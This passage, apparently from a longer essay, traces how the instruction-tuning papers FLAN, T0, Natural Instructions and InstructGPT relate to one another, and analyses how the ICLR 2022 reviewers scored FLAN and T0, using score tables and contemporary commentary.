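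The FLAN and T0 groups had a contact in common, however. Wei and colleagues thank Ellie Pavlick for feedback she gave on the study design midway through the FLAN project, and Pavlick was also working on prompts with Albert Webson, one of T0's lead researchers. The groups could therefore have heard about each other's work before either paper came out, but there is no evidence that they learned details of each other's method.

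OpenAI's first instruct model came too early to have been influenced by the Natural Instructions, FLAN or T0 papers. Google and BigScience knew that OpenAI was selling a model that followed instructions, which may have encouraged them, but Sanh and colleagues could find only one short public statement about it. That statement called the Instruct models "better at understanding and following your instructions" than the base models but did not describe the training data or method, so neither group could have copied the method from it.

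Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to research on human feedback, which began with simulated robots and Atari games and moved on to summarization. They describe the work on public datasets as related research rather than the basis for their method. But OpenAI knew the older multitask research, since its GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers both discuss decaNLP.

The dates and citations fit two lines of work with a common origin better than a single sequence. One ran from decaNLP and T5 through public datasets to FLAN and T0. The other combined OpenAI's language models with its research on human feedback. OpenAI compared the two in the InstructGPT paper by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and comparing the results with its own models.

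## How reviewers and contemporaries received FLAN and T0

The FLAN and T0 papers both appeared at ICLR 2022 (the International Conference on Learning Representations), one of the main machine learning conferences. FLAN received an oral presentation, the conference's highest category, and T0 received a spotlight, the next one down. The reviewers' reasons for rating the papers highly could help explain why three years passed between decaNLP and FLAN. If the idea seemed new to them, that would suggest instruction tuning was a conceptual step nobody had taken before 2021, but if they were rewarding good execution of a familiar idea, the gap needs another explanation.

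### How ICLR judged papers

ICLR reviews papers publicly on the website OpenReview, where anyone can read and comment on submissions before and after the decisions. The deadline for the 2022 conference was 5 October 2021. Reviewers wrote their reviews between 14 October and 1 November and discussed them with the authors from 9 to 29 November. During the discussion, authors could revise their papers and reviewers could change their scores. Under ICLR's *Area Chair Guide*, area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, then recommended whether to accept each one.

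Reviewers gave each paper an overall score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A course page from the University of Virginia reproduces the form for the following year, ICLR 2023, which has six matching options:

| Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 10 | Strong accept, worth highlighting at the conference |
| 8 | Accept, a good paper |
| 6 | Slightly above the threshold for acceptance |
| 5 | Slightly below the threshold |
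| 3 | Reject, not good enough |
| 1 | Strong reject |

The form also has separate scores for technical and empirical novelty, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2022 Venue Overview* lists both for 2022. Technical novelty covers new models, techniques and theoretical insights. Empirical novelty covers new experimental findings, including those from new datasets. Separate scores suit a paper like FLAN, because applying a known method to a larger model may be a small technical contribution and still produce an unexpected result.

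On both scales, the lowest rating is for contributions that are neither significant nor novel, and the highest is for significant contributions that are absent from earlier work. The ratings in between cover contributions that are only marginally significant or novel, and significant ones that are "somewhat new". Because each option combines novelty with importance, even these scores do not measure novelty alone. A reviewer who considered a contribution important but not at all new would have no suitable option.

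### How rare an oral was

ICLR 2022 received 3,422 submissions and accepted 1,095, or 32%. The table shows each decision group with its average review score from Paper Copilot.

| Decision | Papers | Share of submissions | Mean score | Range of paper averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 55 | 1.6% | 7.80 | 5.0–9.0 |
| Spotlight | 174 | 5.1% | 7.33 | 5.6–8.6 |
| Poster | 866 | 25.3% | 6.38 | 4.5–8.0 |
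| Reject | 1,582 | 46.2% | 4.68 | 1.0–7.5 |

About one submission in 62 became an oral, and about one in 15 became an oral or a spotlight. Decisions did not strictly follow average scores, since ICLR gave an oral to a paper that averaged 5.0 and rejected one that averaged 7.5.

### FLAN's four scores of 8

All four of FLAN's reviewers gave it an 8 and kept that score after the discussion. Fourteen submissions had a higher final average and about 80 others tied with FLAN, which puts it in roughly the top 3% by score.

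All four reviewers gave FLAN an 8, which means "accept, good paper" on the 2023 form. A 10 is the score for papers that the conference should highlight, but ICLR gave FLAN an oral without any 10s. Among other papers with four 8s, *Emergent Communication at Scale* became only a spotlight and *NeuPL: Neural Population Learning* only a poster. The people running the conference therefore made a further judgement when they chose FLAN for an oral, and we can't tell from the scores what they based it on.

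The reviewers also rated their confidence in their initial reviews at an average of 4 out of 5. On the 2023 form, a 4 means the reviewer is confident but may have missed some related work, though this is unlikely.

### T0's split scores

T0's final scores were 8, 8, 6 and 3. Their average, 6.25, is below the mean for posters, and 720 submissions had higher averages. T0's initial average was at most 7.0, because T0 is missing from a list of the 99 submissions with the highest initial averages, and the lowest average on that list is 7.0.

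One reviewer's score of 3 accounts for most of the difference between T0's average and FLAN's. Without it, T0 would have averaged 7.33, the same as the mean for spotlights. T0's scores span five points, much more than the 1.75-point gap between the two papers' averages. With only four reviewers per paper, I would not read much into that gap.

Other papers with the same four scores had very different outcomes:

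| Paper | Final scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 8, 6, 3, 8 | Spotlight |
| *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* | 3, 8, 6, 8 | Spotlight |
| *Goal-Directed Planning via Hindsight Experience Replay* | 8, 3, 8, 6 | Poster |
| *CIC: Contrastive Intrinsic Control* | 3, 8, 8, 6 | Reject |

The area chair probably had good reasons for discounting the score of 3, since T0's average score alone would not normally have earned it a spotlight. They may have been the quality of that review, the authors' reply, or the importance of the released models and prompts.

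These scores come from the public OpenReview crawl described in Ecosyste.ms' *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2022 OpenReview Data*. Its list of submissions, sorted by average rating, gives overall scores and decisions but no novelty scores or written reviews. The ratings show that FLAN's reviewers agreed and T0's did not. We can't tell from them whether any reviewer objected to either paper for lack of novelty or noticed how similar the two papers were.

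### Which earlier work counted

ICLR did not require authors to compare their work with contemporaneous papers. A peer-reviewed paper counted as contemporaneous if it came out on or after 5 June 2021, four months before the deadline. ICLR also allowed reviewers to excuse authors for not knowing about papers available only as preprints. It asked area chairs to pay particular attention to the definition of contemporaneous work when checking reviews.

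Some of the closest earlier work to FLAN and T0 was recent. Natural Instructions, for example, was still only a preprint, so ICLR could have excused both groups for not knowing about it. ICLR could also have excused them for not knowing about each other's work, since FLAN had been a preprint for only a month at the deadline and T0 was not yet public.

FLAN and T0 both cited Natural Instructions anyway, and T0 also cited FLAN, so their reviewers could see that related work existed. But a reviewer who followed ICLR's rules could fairly have given either paper full credit for an idea that had appeared in a preprint six months earlier. Those rules make sense for a conference because authors need time to run comparisons, but they are too lenient for deciding who had an idea first.

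The reviewers may also have known the papers before they began reviewing them. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but FLAN had been public under its authors' names for 41 days when reviewing opened, and Sanh and colleagues posted T0 on the second day of the reviewing period. A reviewer who had seen either preprint could have been impressed by the institution behind it or found the result less surprising the second time, so any effect could have been favorable or unfavorable.

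### How other readers described the papers

Rohin Shah summarized FLAN in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, directly after the meta-tuning paper from April 2021. He wrote that FLAN "applies the approach from the previous paper" to a much larger model. On this reading, FLAN's main contribution was to scale up an existing method.

There is a good case for this reading. Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) had already described, in general terms, the aim of training a model to specialize in answering prompts while still generalizing to unseen tasks. They did so in *Meta-tuning Language Models to Answer Prompts Better*, the first version of the meta-tuning paper. The two projects also prepared their data and tested their models in much the same way.

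However, Shah also listed several differences. FLAN's model followed instructions instead of only answering questions, and its training included tasks that required writing, such as summarization and reversed classification. Shah singled out the list of permitted answers in FLAN's prompts. He compared the problem it solves to vote splitting, in which similar candidates divide their supporters and a less popular candidate wins.

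He regretted that the paper had no few-shot results for the tuned model. That comment and his count of 19 wins over zero-shot GPT-3 match the first version of the paper, while the final version includes few-shot results. Conference reviewers could have asked for the same experiment, but the addition alone does not show that they did.

Shah's summary suggests that not all contemporaries saw FLAN as unprecedented. Shah, who did not have to decide whether to accept the paper, compared it with its closest predecessor, the meta-tuning paper. His phrase "applies the approach" describes how similar the methods are, but it is not evidence that Google's researchers got the idea from that paper.

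In notes on a talk that Jason Wei, FLAN's first author, gave at Stanford, Rylan Schaeffer (2022) also wrote that the "idea is simple" and described it as fine-tuning on a collection of tasks expressed in natural language. Wei and colleagues call it "a simple method" in the first sentence of their abstract. Neither description suggests that the technique itself was the surprising part, though a simple idea can still be new and researchers often use "simple" as praise.

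Coverage of T0 put more weight on the training data. InfoQ (2021), a news site for software developers, reported in November that the key feature was the use of natural-language prompts to specify tasks. It also gave the researchers' hypothesis that this format would help a model with fewer parameters generalize to unseen tasks. This account gives T0 a different selling point from FLAN, although the two methods are nearly the same. Someone who read only this article might reasonably think of T0 as a way to make models smaller.

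### The routes of Natural Instructions and InstructGPT

The Natural Instructions paper appeared at ACL 2022, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 13 months after the preprint. FLAN took less than eight months from preprint to conference and T0 about six. Mishra and colleagues substantially revised the Natural Instructions dataset and experiments between preprint and conference. The longer wait may reflect those revisions, a late submission or an earlier rejection, so it does not show that reviewers thought less of the paper.

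InstructGPT appeared at NeurIPS 2022, almost nine months after its preprint and well after OpenAI had made the models the default for its customers. Its reviewers could compare the paper with published versions of FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions, and many could have used the models themselves, so they were judging a very different kind of submission from the one FLAN's reviewers read in October 2021.

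All four papers passed peer review at major conferences. The outcomes are otherwise hard to compare because each conference has its own reviewers, criteria and scoring form.

### From good reviews to a new idea

The main problem with using ICLR's overall scores as evidence of novelty is that reviewers were judging much more than novelty. ICLR listed new findings as one possible strength, alongside clarity, technical correctness, rigorous experiments and reproducibility. It then asked reviewers to answer three questions before making a recommendation:

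1. What question or problem does the paper address?
2. Is the approach well motivated, and does the paper place it properly in the literature?
3. Do the results support the claims?

FLAN had a clear question, cited its predecessors and tested its claims with experiments on task clusters, model size and the role of instructions. A paper could do well on all three with an idea that other researchers had already published, so four scores of 8 would be unsurprising even if every reviewer had considered the basic method familiar.

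LoRA, now the dominant lightweight tuning method, was a poster at the same conference. It introduced a new way to adapt a model, and its reviewers gave it 6, 8, 6 and 8. FLAN took most of its method from earlier work, yet it averaged a point higher and became an oral. *ExT5*, the multitask pre-training paper from November 2021, averaged 6.75, half a point more than T0, but also became a poster. These are only a few cases, but they give little reason to treat scores or presentation categories as a ranking of new ideas.

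FLAN and T0 may also be an unrepresentative sample. They are interesting now because they became influential, and influential papers may be unusually likely to have had good reviews. A better test would compare the technical novelty scores of all ICLR submissions on multitask training and prompting, including the rejected ones, with how much of each method had appeared before. Even that test would only show what reviewers in late 2021 regarded as new, and some of them may not have known about decaNLP or ZEST.
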